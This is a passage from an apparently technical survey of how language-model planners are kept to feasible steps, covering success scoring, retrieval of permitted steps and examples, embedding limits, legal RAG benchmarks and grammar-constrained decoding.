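SayCan has to score every skill before every step, which takes a lot of computation when skills combine freely, as in "pick up X and put it on Y". *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) applies the weights to individual tokens instead. At each position, it multiplies the language model's probability for a token by a score for whether the command so far suits the scene. The amount of computation no longer depends on the number of possible commands, and the model can write commands that nobody has listed.

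The second score has to work on unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score well if the robot can grasp anything, and the score should fall only when the next words name an object out of reach. Choosing the best token each time can therefore produce a partial command with no good continuation. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished commands and comparing them as they grow.

Huang, Xia and colleagues obtained the second score in different ways for different tasks. On a simulated tabletop, they used a controller trained on demonstrations, which rates each point in an image as a place to grasp or put down an object. Adding this score and beam search raised the language model's success rate on new tasks with blocks and bowls from 28% to 50%. In a simulated maze, where the score was a value function from reinforcement learning, success on the hardest tasks rose from 54% to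 88%.

Hand-written rules can also supply the score. When the robot packed boxes, any command containing "knife" or "red" got a weight near zero because knives and red boxes stood for hazards. Other rules favored objects that a user preferred. Success rose from 11% to 79%. The language model alone apparently had no access to these requirements, so part of the gain came from supplying them.

In a real kitchen, the score came from an object detector that had not been trained on robot data. The language model first wrote an explanation of the request, using the detector's scores when it named an object. SayCan's method then chose the skills. For requests that left the object open, such as "bring me the fruit", the share of correct plans rose from 33% with SayCan to 58%. Both methods scored 85% on requests that named the object. Because the new method added both a written explanation and a detector,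 the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

In a direct comparison, SayCan, which scores whole skills, succeeded on 64% of tasks. Grounded Decoding, which weights tokens, succeeded on 60% with beam search and 50% without it. SayCan used about 26 times as many tokens as Grounded Decoding with beam search, and about 114 times as many as the version without it.

Huang, Xia and colleagues also plotted all the tabletop commands by their embeddings and marked which were feasible in four scenes. The feasible commands did not always lie close together, which is direct evidence that similarity in meaning is a poor guide to what a robot can do at a given moment.

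### Letting a program propose the candidates

In some domains, software can list the valid next steps exactly, so there is no need to estimate their chance of success. *Don't Generate, Discriminate* (Gu, Deng and Su, 2022) applies this in Pangu, a system that answers questions from Freebase, a database of about 3 billion facts. Pangu's plans are queries. A search program proposes them, and the language model only ranks them.

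For a question about Java, the program looks up every relation that the database records for Java and builds a short query from each. The language model scores how well each query matches the question. The program keeps the highest-scoring queries, runs them, and uses the results to build longer valid queries. It stops when none of the longer queries scores higher than the best one so far. Running a partial query is safe because it only reads the database, whereas a robot that carries out part of a plan may spill something.

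Pangu learns to rank from pairs of questions and correct queries. Gu and colleagues measured its answers with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when answers are wrong or right answers are missing. In their results table for the GraphQ question set, Pangu with a small language model scores 52.0, and ArcaneQA, the best earlier system, scores 34.3. The paper's text gives 48.2 and 31.8 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the gain is 16 to 18 points.

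ArcaneQA also guaranteed valid queries, by blocking invalid tokens, and it used the same small language model, so validity cannot explain the difference. Gu and colleagues suggest that one wrong token early in a query can commit ArcaneQA to a valid query for a different question, while Pangu compares larger pieces of a query. They also found that Pangu's scores varied less between queries it had seen in training and new ones.

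With Codex and ten solved examples, Pangu reached 42.8 on GraphQ without further training. On WebQSP, a set of simpler questions, the same setup scored 45.9, far below the 78.8 of the best earlier system trained on the full data. Pangu also took about twice as long as ArcaneQA because it scored many candidates. The method depends on a program that can list valid steps, which is harder to write for a kitchen than for a database.

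### Looking beyond the next step

A feasible step isn't always useful. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, a robot may be able to pick up either a red key or a green ball when only the ball would bring it closer to the goal. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) therefore scores each step by multiplying the language model's probability for it, its feasibility and its expected payoff.

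Both added scores come from small text models trained on successful runs by a planning program or by people, with 400 runs for BabyAI and about 800 for each of the other domains. The feasibility model learns to pick the expert's next step from a set that also contains a step from elsewhere in the same run and a step from a different run. Some of these other steps may also have been possible at that point, so the model probably learns something closer to what an expert would do next than to what is feasible.

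The payoff model learns to predict a number that shrinks with distance from the end of the run. The last step is worth 1. With a discount of 0.6, the step before it is worth 0.6 and the one before that 0.36. Steps from other runs are worth 0. Each model can offset the other's errors. For example, the payoff model tends to give "done" a high score too early, and the feasibility model lowers it because the goal isn't met yet.

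The table shows how many of 100 plans reached the goal when Vicuna, an open 13-billion-parameter language model, proposed the steps and the software took the best-scoring step each time.

| Domain | Language model alone | With feasibility | With feasibility and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| Blocks in bowls | 51 | 52 | 54 |
| BabyAI | 62 | 81 | 88 |
| VirtualHome | 32 | 49 | 52 |

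Most of the improvement came from feasibility, and only in two domains. The payoff score had a clearer effect on efficiency in some tests. In VirtualHome, with feasibility alone, 23 of 100 plans were as short as the reference plan. Adding payoff raised that to 29.

None of these scores can help if the right step is missing from the model's proposals. Hazra and colleagues tested this by replacing Vicuna with a proposer that always offered the correct step and two wrong ones. Success with all three scores rose from 50 to 92 in Tower of Hanoi, so missing proposals had caused most of the failures there. In VirtualHome it rose only from 52 to 64. The remaining 36 plans failed even though the correct step was always available, so the scores must have ranked a wrong step above it.

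A robot may also need to look ahead because how it performs one step can affect whether a later one succeeds. To reach a distant block, it can pick up a hook and pull the block closer, but the pull works only if the robot grips the hook in the right place. Many grips count as a successful "pick up the hook", and SayCan does not favour those that make the pull possible. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) predicts the state after each skill, multiplies the success probabilities along the whole sequence, and chooses the grips and positions that give the highest product. It solved 82% of a set of tasks designed around such dependencies, compared with 13% for earlier planners of SayCan's kind. It must be given the position of every relevant object in advance.

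### Estimates that mislead in unfamiliar scenes

A success estimate learned from past runs may be wrong in a scene unlike those runs. Because the scores are multiplied, one very low estimate can then rule out a good step. For example, the language model might score the right step 0.8 and a wrong step 0.1, while the feasibility model scores them 0.05 and 0.6. The products are 0.04 and 0.06, so the planner chooses the wrong step.

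Hazra and colleagues observed a severe loss of this kind when they tested the blocks-in-bowls task with new colors and more blocks, using the language model Flan-T5 to propose steps. On its own, Flan-T5 reached the goal in 94 of 100 cases. Adding the feasibility score reduced this to 26, and adding payoff as well reduced it to 18. In familiar scenes, all three versions had scored 96. The small models, trained on 800 runs, could not handle a new color as the language model could.

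The same scores helped in other unfamiliar scenes. In BabyAI, with more rooms and distracting objects, Flan-T5 alone reached the goal in 1 of 100 cases, and adding the feasibility scores raised this to 28. A learned filter seems most harmful when the language model is already good at the task, because there are then many correct steps it could reject and few wrong ones to catch.

An estimate can also be too high, so that the robot attempts something it can't do. To guard against this, Lin and colleagues train several copies of the estimator and reject a plan when their estimates differ too much. Copies trained on the same data tend to give similar estimates in familiar situations and different ones in unfamiliar situations, although they can still all be wrong in the same way.

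Another safeguard is to monitor the robot while it works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that check for inconsistent movements or a lack of progress and don't need examples of past failures. The dissertation still treats the difference between training and deployment as a central problem for learned robot skills. Such monitors can stop a failing run, while the verifiers discussed later check steps or whole plans.

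### Using object properties instead of past runs

Collecting runs for every new setting takes a lot of work. *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by looking up general facts about objects. When the robot's camera detects a knife, the software queries ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and may find that a knife is a sharp object. It keeps the facts whose embeddings are similar enough to those of properties such as "fragile" or "dangerous", and a language model uses these facts to fill in a list of properties for each object. Another part of the system uses ConceptNet to interpret vague requests.

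The planner prompts the language model gpt-4o-mini five times for the next action, and an action's first score is the share of answers that name it. The second score multiplies the detector's confidence, whether the object fits the gripper, and a fixed penalty for fragile or dangerous objects. Neither score requires training on robot runs. But the second score is no longer a probability of success, since a robot may be able to pick up a knife that it should leave alone.

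The second score may also have little influence. The five requests use the model's most repeatable setting, so all five will often name the same action. Every other action then scores zero, and no penalty can change the choice. Leanza and colleagues nevertheless report that the penalty for fragile objects was decisive in some tasks, such as one where the robot had to avoid breaking a ceramic bowl.

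They compared the system with a version of SayCan that used the same language model, running each task ten times.

| Type of task | SayCan, re-run | ConceptBot without ConceptNet | ConceptBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request names the objects | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Request is ambiguous | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Request only implies the task | 31% | 64% | 87% |
| Task involves a risk | 15% | 58% | 76% |
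| Sorting by material | 20% | 51% | 70% |
| Separating toxic items | 36% | 56% | 86% |

ConceptNet's facts account for 18 to 30 percentage points in the last four rows. On the implied and risky tasks, most of the lead over SayCan remained without those facts, and presumably came from the extra prompts about properties and intentions.

The comparison also favored ConceptBot in several ways. There were only eight risky tasks, and if a task had several solutions, only the safest and most stable one counted as correct. SayCan's estimate of a step's chance of success was not meant to measure safety. The re-run also appears to use SayCan's public tabletop version, in which an object detector replaces the learned value function, so it doesn't show whether object properties work better than values learned from past runs.

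ConceptNet has gaps in specialized domains, and finding the right fact doesn't ensure that the planner uses it. In one test, the robot had to put items made only of paper into a bin. The software correctly listed plastic and wax among the materials in transfer paper, but the planner put it in the bin anyway.

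## Retrieving permitted steps and worked examples, 2020 to 2025

Similarity and success filters act on steps that a model has already proposed or scored. Retrieval acts earlier, by changing what the model reads before it plans. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this approach its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system it describes answered questions using 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. One small model embedded every passage in advance, and another embedded each question when it arrived. The software fetched the passages that scored highest against the question, and the language model BART wrote answers from the question and a passage. The system calculated an answer's overall probability by averaging its probability given each fetched passage, weighted by how well that passage matched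 the question.

Because of this average, the search and the writing can be trained together. Suppose one passage has a weight of 0.7 and leads BART to the right answer with probability 0.9, while another has a weight of 0.3 and leads to it with probability 0.1. The right answer then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Training can raise this number by improving BART's answers or by shifting weight toward the helpful passage, so it needs only questions and answers. However, Lewis and colleagues started from a search model that had already learned to find passages containing answers. On the Natural Questions test, the system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a much larger model without retrieval. Replacing the stored passages also updated the system's knowledge without retraining.

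### Fetching steps instead of facts

For planning, the stored records can be the permitted steps. The software embeds every step in advance and keeps the embeddings in an index. When a request arrives, the software embeds it, fetches the steps with the most similar embeddings, and adds them to the prompt that the language model uses to write a plan.

Nearest-action matching, which Huang and colleagues used in VirtualHome, compares the same kinds of embeddings as retrieval, but the software makes the final choice, so a poor match goes straight into the plan. Retrieval gives the model several candidates, and the model can reject the poor ones. Retrieval makes hallucinated steps less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the model can still invent a step even when good candidates are available.

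The software company ServiceNow used this method in a product that turns written requests into workflows, which are automated office procedures. A workflow usually has a trigger, such as a new record in a database table, followed by a series of steps. Tens of thousands of steps are possible, and every customer can add more, so the full list is too long for a prompt. Training a separate language model for each customer would be expensive, so Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used one language model for all customers and gave each customer's installation its own index.

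### Training the search

General-purpose embedding models were poor at this search, probably because they had learned to compare ordinary sentences, while the index held step names in JSON, a text format for structured data. The small model that ServiceNow chose could suggest up to 15 steps and ten tables, and it found 42.5% of the steps and 17.0% of the tables that a workflow needed (its recall).

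Béchard and Marquez Ayala trained this model further on about 15,000 pairs of requests and steps and 1,500 pairs of requests and tables. For each pair, training reduced this loss:

```
loss = ½ × [ Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(0, ½ − D)² ]
```

D is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the request and the step. Y is 1 if the step belongs in the requested workflow and 0 if it doesn't. A correct step with a similarity of 0.6 has D = 0.4 and a loss of ½ × 0.4² = 0.08, which training can reduce by moving the two embeddings closer together. A wrong step with a similarity of 0.9 has D = 0.1 and a loss of ½ × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.08, which training can reduce by moving them apart. Once the similarity of a wrong step falls to 0.5, its loss is zero and training no longer moves the embeddings apart.

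The choice of wrong steps affected the result. Béchard and Marquez Ayala picked some at random, some because they shared words with the request, and some because the search model ranked them highly. Using all three kinds raised recall to 74.3% for steps and 76.6% for tables. A general-purpose model more than 40 times as large reached only 56.1% and 48.9%, so training on the domain helped much more than model size.

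### One request, from text to JSON

One of their examples asks the system to log the time and date when a new issue arrives, and to create a copy in the problem table. The search suggests the tables "issue" and "problem" and the steps "log", "update_record" and "create_record". The software puts these suggestions before the request, and the language model is expected to write a workflow like this (slightly simplified):

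```
{"trigger": {"type": "row_create", "table": "issue"},
 "steps": [{"step": 1, "name": "log"},
           {"step": 2, "name": "create_record"}]}
```

The model can copy "issue", "log" and "create_record" from the suggestions but must leave out "update_record". The trigger type, "row_create", is not among the suggestions. Béchard and Marquez Ayala excluded the most common steps from the suggestions because they expected the model to memorize them during training.

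Apart from those common steps, the suggestions in the training examples always included every step the workflow needed, so the model was not trained to handle missing suggestions. In use, the search misses about a quarter of the needed steps.

### Fewer invented names, but similar plans

Béchard and Marquez Ayala tested the system on 157 requests typed by expert users. They trained versions of StarCoderBase, an open code-writing model, with and without retrieved suggestions. Step overlap measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the generated steps match those in the reference workflow, ignoring their order.

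| Model size | Retrieval | Invented steps | Invented tables | Step overlap | Trigger exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | no | 14.0% | 21.4% | 0.648 | 55.1% |
| 3 billion | yes | 1.7% | 3.0% | 0.641 | 61.5% |
| 7 billion | no | 13.7% | 20.6% | 0.669 | 54.7% |
| 7 billion | yes | 1.9% | 4.2% | 0.672 | 66.4% |
| 15.5 billion | no | 16.0% | 19.4% | 0.662 | 63.2% |
| 15.5 billion | yes | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.667 | 66.7% |

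Retrieval removed most of the invented names at every size shown. But step overlap hardly changed, which suggests the model usually replaced an invented step with nothing or with a real step that was also wrong. Triggers did improve, perhaps because a trigger counts as right only if its table name is also right.

The deployed product still checks each workflow after the model writes it, marks any steps that don't exist, and urges the user to fix them.

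The system also had to work for customers whose steps were not in its training data. Béchard and Marquez Ayala tested the 7-billion-parameter model on workflows from five other installations, where between 7% and 76% of the steps were new to it. On average, the model invented 1.8% of steps and 6.6% of tables, close to the earlier results. The rate for tables varied from 3.3% to about 15%, but the two installations with the highest rates had only 21 and 11 workflows that needed a table, so a rate of 15% means only a few invented names.

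When the researchers withheld the suggestions from the same model, invented tables rose to 42.8% and step overlap fell from 0.714 to 0.629. Suggestions therefore seem to help more with choosing the right steps when those steps are unfamiliar. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit because this model was trained with suggestions. Invented steps stayed at about 2% without suggestions because the model used steps from its training data instead.

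### What perfect retrieval would fix

A missing suggestion can spoil a workflow. To find out how many errors start that way, Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, tested a later version of the ServiceNow system, which outlines the steps and then fills in their details, with retrieval at both stages. The researchers simulated perfect retrieval by including every step of the reference workflow among the suggestions. They scored the outlines for 108 requests by the number of edits needed to match the reference workflow, with 100 for an exact match.

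| Model | Normal retrieval | Perfect retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow's trained 12-billion-parameter model | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 70.2 |

Perfect retrieval added between 1.3 and 4.2 points. GPT-4o gained the most but was still about 25 points short of a perfect score. Marquez Ayala and colleagues concluded that most errors came from the language models, which chose or arranged steps badly even when given the right ones.

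In the error analysis, ServiceNow's model often wrote a loop without the step that looks up the records to loop over. Some requests also left steps unstated, such as the loop and the update implied by "Look up incident tasks and close them". ServiceNow's model scored higher than GPT-4o on these requests (65.1 compared with 58.5), probably because it was trained on similar ones.

The conclusion is less certain for complete workflows, because the test covered only outlines and did not supply perfect table names or values for the details. The scores also understate how good the outlines were, since each request had only one reference workflow and a different outline could be just as useful. Still, on 30 workflows that experts also rated, the scores correlated fairly well with the ratings (0.78).

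### Searching with a draft plan

A request is often a poor search query because it doesn't mention most of the steps needed to carry it out. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Open Grounded Planning*, studied this problem using instructions from the website wikiHow. They divided the instructions into 19 categories, such as health and travel, and pooled the steps in each category into one list. The lists averaged more than 20,000 actions, and the largest had 75,186. A model had to use only actions from the list to plan tasks such as building a brooder for chicks.

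They compared five ways of searching:

- Search by task name fetches actions similar to the name of the task, and the model selects and orders them.
- Search by draft plan has the model write a free plan, then fetches actions similar to its steps.
- Step-by-step selection has the model describe one step at a time and choose from the actions closest to it.
- Selection with backtracking works in the same way but lets the model reject all the candidates and return to an earlier step.
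- Retrieve and rewrite starts from a draft and repeatedly revises the whole plan, replacing steps that are not on the list.

The table gives the results for GPT-3.5 and for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Guo and colleagues trained on good plans written by GPT-3.5. A plan passed if all its actions were on the list and ChatGPT preferred it to the plan on wikiHow, so a plan as good as wikiHow's should pass about half the time.

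| Search method | GPT-3.5, all on list | GPT-3.5, passed | Trained Llama 2, all on list | Trained Llama 2, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task name | 96.0% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 47.4% |
| Draft plan | 69.5% | 41.8% | 99.1% | 57.7% |
| Step by step | 93.4% | 19.8% | 99.8% | 24.2% |
| With backtracking | 98.8% | 50.2% | 99.1% | 53.0% |
| Retrieve and rewrite | 93.0% | 54.6% | 98.3% | 60.5% |

Guo and colleagues call the share of plans with every action on the list "executability", but they did not run the plans or check their preconditions. Meeting this easier standard was a poor indicator of quality. The trained model used only listed actions in 99.8% of its step-by-step plans, but just 24.2% passed. These plans were often incomplete because the model never evaluated the plan as a whole.

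Searching with a draft produced better plans but led GPT-3.5 to copy the draft's wording, so a smaller share of its plans used only steps from the list. Training Llama 2 almost eliminated this problem. With retrieve and rewrite, GPT-3.5 passed 47.0% of tasks using VirtualHome's list of 47,522 steps, compared with 26.5% when it searched by task name.

The number of suggestions also mattered. In a test with GPT-3.5 on computing tasks, the pass rate was highest with 20 suggestions. With only five, the model sometimes invented steps to fill the gaps. With many more than 20, its plans were more complete, but it followed the rules less often.

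ChatGPT's judgments are a weak point in these results. Guo and colleagues reduced its known biases by showing each pair of plans in both orders and telling it to penalize redundant steps, but acknowledge that some bias remained.

### Worked examples

A solved task shows a model how to combine steps, which a list of permitted steps doesn't. Huang and colleagues had already put one similar solved task in each prompt. In *LLM-Planner*, Song, Sadler and colleagues (2022) used nine. They tested GPT-3 on ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks in which the agent sees through a camera. They kept only 100 of the more than 21,000 training examples. For each new instruction, the software embedded the text and retrieved the nine examples with the closest embeddings.

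In tests on the 100 examples, GPT-3's plans matched the reference exactly 40.6% of the time with the most similar examples and 17.5% with random ones. The software also slightly raised the probability of tokens for permitted actions and objects in view, but removing this adjustment lowered the exact-match rate by only 2.5 points.

In the simulator, the system finished 16.4% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms when it had step-by-step instructions, compared with 0.6% for an earlier planner trained on the same 100 examples. Success was much lower than plan accuracy partly because the agent also had to find and handle the objects. When the agent got stuck, the software added the objects seen so far to the prompt and asked GPT-3 for a new plan. For instance, if the agent couldn't find a potato but had seen a fridge, the new plan could send it to look there. Without step-by-step instructions, replanning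 raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 11.6% to 13.4%.

### Similar problems with different plans

Similar wording is a good guide only if similar requests need similar plans. Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, give a counterexample with a tower of 100 blocks. "Put b1 on the table" and "put b100 on the table" have almost the same wording, but if b1 is at the top and b100 at the bottom, the first request takes a single move and the second requires taking the whole tower apart.

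Their method, GRASE-DC, therefore compares plans. It ignores object names and finds the longest unbroken run of actions that two plans share. The similarity is the square of that run's length, divided by the product of the plans' lengths. For example, one plan might be "unstack, put down, pick up, stack", and another might be the same plan with "unstack, put down" added at the start. They share a run of four actions, so their similarity is 4² / (4 × 6) = 0.67.

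A new problem has no plan yet to compare with those of the stored examples, so the language model first writes a draft using random examples. The software then ranks the stored examples by how similar their plans are to the draft. It drops the less similar ones, groups the rest to avoid near-duplicates, and takes a few from each group. The model writes the final plan with these examples in the prompt. A faulty draft can still be useful if it contains roughly the right kinds of actions.

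Zhao and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on 300 problems in each of four PDDL domains. The table shows the effect of ranking by draft plan, before the grouping step.

| Domain | Random examples | Examples ranked by draft plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 43.0% | 58.0% |
| Minigrid (moving through a grid) | 58.0% | 64.3% |
| Tetris | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Logistics (deliveries) | 20.7% | 26.0% |

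Grouping raised the gains over random examples to between about 11 and 40 points, while using 27.3% fewer examples on average. Software checked every plan against the rules, so these results don't depend on a language model's judgment. Performance improved by up to a further 18.9% when the method used the same checker to find failed drafts and repeated the selection.

The examples also helped with harder problems than the ones they came from. In Blocksworld, every stored example had three to seven blocks. On problems with eight to 20 blocks, the share solved was about 23 percentage points higher with examples chosen by GRASE-DC than with random ones.

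Choosing examples with similar descriptions did worse than choosing at random in Blocksworld and Minigrid. It did well in Logistics, where the objects largely determine the actions; for example, an airplane can only fly between airports. The same is probably true of ALFRED, which has only seven types of task, and would explain why similar instructions worked so well for LLM-Planner. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhao and colleagues measured similarity by shared words, while Song and colleagues used embeddings.

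### Missing entries and the limits of one embedding

When retrieval misses an entry, the resulting plan may run without warning. In one of Béchard and Marquez Ayala's examples, a user wanted the workflow to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service. The search failed to suggest "send_slack_message", so the model used the common step "send_notification". Because that step exists, a check for invented names would accept it.

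Béchard and Marquez Ayala suggest splitting a long request into parts and searching for each one. This would help if a single embedding has trouble representing several needs at once. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that there is a limit of this kind. Suppose an index has *n* entries, and every possible set of *k* entries is the right result for some query. Suppose also that the right entries must outscore the others by a margin of at least 2γ, using embeddings of length 1. The number of dimensions *d*, meaning how many numbers each embedding contains, must then satisfy

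```
d ≥ ln(number of sets of k entries) / ln(1 + 1/γ)
```

The proof treats the queries as points in space. Two queries with different correct results must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries cannot overlap. All the balls must fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which limits how many there can be, though the limit rises with the number of dimensions.

For a margin of 0.2 and a million entries, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions to retrieve every possible pair and 3,296 to retrieve every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096 dimensions. Plans usually need far fewer than 1,000 entries. Retrieving any ten of VirtualHome's 47,522 steps requires at least 39 dimensions, and ServiceNow's small search model has 768. The formula gives only a lower bound, and real models need more, but it gives little reason to think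 that the number of dimensions is the main obstacle for short plans.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and questions such as who likes apples. Each question has two right answers. The best embedding models found less than 20% of these answers in their top 100 results, while BM25, an older method based on shared words, scored almost perfectly. But on a smaller version of the test, replacing words with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it could read all 46 descriptions in the smaller version at once, which suggests using a language model to recheck a short list of search results.

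The theorem doesn't explain these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the small version if a program can adjust the embeddings freely, but models with far more dimensions still failed. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause on 20 sets of search tasks. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the right answers to calculate how well the best possible query embedding could do. It could find at least 95% of the right documents on nearly every set, while trained models' query embeddings rarely found more than 50%.

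Further training helped mainly with queries the models had already seen. On one group of difficult questions, a trained version of Qwen3 found 98% of the right documents for training queries but only 25% for new ones. This suggests that the document embeddings were usually suitable, but the models had not learned to embed new queries near the right documents. Some of what ServiceNow's search model learned did carry over to new requests, perhaps because many requests need the same steps.

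One alternative is to give each text several embeddings, usually one per token, and compare them separately. On LIMIT, a trained model of this type found 99.8% of the right answers to new questions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that, for some artificial tasks, the number of dimensions a single embedding needs grows exponentially with problem size. However, storing many embeddings per text takes more space, and the tasks in the proof are not plans.

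### Conflicting passages and commercial legal tools

Even a successful search can return passages that conflict, no longer apply or don't settle the question. Law is a good place to study this because a rule may hold in one state but not another, or only until a court overturns it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a search for similar text can easily miss these differences. The language model may also follow a general rule over a special rule that conflicts with it, because the general one appeared more often in training. In an early trial, the research tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law using a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

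Legal publishers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations, and one promised "100% hallucination-free" citations. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools with more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. This definition is broader than the one in the ServiceNow tests, which counted invented steps and tables. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

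Those products have changed since then, but newer tests have also found many errors. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. They tested features that compare laws across states, so the results don't show whether the tools from 2024 improved. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. An ordinary RAG system from an earlier study scored 66% in their results table, although their abstract gives 70%. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the laws that existed, while Westlaw AI found most of them but also reported many that didn't exist. The researchers had to shorten the background information to fit Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question, which may have lowered its score.

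In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defense lawyers asked NotebookLM, Google's RAG application, 100 questions. They found problems in 66% of the answers, including invented citations and a failure to address finer points of legal context, even though NotebookLM had a small set of relevant legal briefs to draw on.

The best system in Afane and colleagues' test, STARA, relies less on similarity. It records where each provision sits in the legal code and adds the definitions and cross-references needed to understand it. It can narrow the search with keywords, and a language model then judges whether each remaining provision is relevant. STARA scored 83%. Many of its apparent errors were laws that government attorneys had left out of the reference answers, and correcting these raised its score to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial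 tools, and some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so the uncorrected 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. Reading so many provisions takes more computation than fetching the nearest few, and a keyword filter can still exclude a law that uses different words.

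## Checking steps against written rules, 2022 to 2026

Retrieval shows a model permitted steps, but the model can still write something else. A written rule can be stricter, because a program can test each step against it and block or repair any that fail. Some rules cover only the form of a command, while others cover its preconditions.

### Blocking words that cannot lead to a permitted step

Grammar-constrained decoding enforces rules of form while the model is writing. A grammar is a set of rules that defines every permitted string. This small one allows six steps:

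```
step  → "open" place | "take" item | "heat" item
place → "microwave" | "fridge"
item  → "mug" | "plate"
```

The bar means "or". Before the software picks each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a complete permitted step. The software then masks all the others by setting their probabilities to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

Suppose each word is one token, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to starting the next step with "microwave" (as in "microwave the mug"), 0.3 to "take" and 0.2 to "heat". No permitted step begins with "microwave", so masking removes it, which raises the probability of "take" to 0.6 and "heat" to 0.4. If the software picks "take", only "mug" or "plate" can follow.

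Every finished step is therefore one of the six, with no invented verbs or objects. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this guarantee doesn't cover whether the model finishes or whether its output is correct. This grammar permits "take mug" when the mug is behind a closed microwave door, and "heat plate" when the person asked for a hot mug.

Tokens are often pieces of words that don't line up with the words in a grammar, so the mask can be wrong. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) addresses this with a decoder that provably computes the correct mask.

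### How masking shifts the model's choice

Masking tests only whether a token *can* lead to a permitted step, not how likely the model is to finish one from there. Suppose that after "take" the model writes "out" with probability 0.9 and "mug" with 0.1, and after "heat" it writes "mug" with 0.9 and "the" with 0.1.

| Step | Model's own probability | Share among permitted steps | Probability with masking |
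|---|---|---|---|
| take mug | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.21 = 14% | 60% |
| heat mug | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.21 = 86% | 40% |

The model gives "heat mug" six times the probability of "take mug". Masking makes "take mug" the more likely result because the mask blocks "out" only after the software has committed to "take".

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a grammar permits 17 five-digit strings and the model assigns them equal probability. Only one of them begins with 0, and masking gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17.

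The exact correction multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely, would produce a permitted string. In the mug example this gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "take" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "heat", which restores the 14% and 86%. Calculating this chance is impractical for real grammars because there are too many continuations to add up. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes an earlier method that estimates the chance by repeatedly sampling outputs and learning from the invalid ones.

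Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model once for each grammar. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs to estimate how likely the text so far is to end up valid, using information the parser already keeps. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, the corrected probabilities were four to five times closer to the ideal ones than with masking alone, measured by KL divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while the repeated-sampling method took up to 20 times as long. The correction only restores the language model's own probabilities, so it doesn't help when the language model gives the wrong step a higher probability.

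### What masking does to accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot lower the probability of the right answer, provided that the answer satisfies the constraint and that the prompt, the reasoning and the required format stay the same. At each token, masking divides by *Z*, the total probability of the permitted tokens, which is at most 1:

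```
P(answer with masking) = P(answer without masking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ...)
```

For "heat mug", this is 0.18 / (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40. But the probability of "take mug" also rises, to 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.60. The proof is therefore compatible with the distortion described above, because masking makes the right step more likely but can increase the probability of a wrong step even more.

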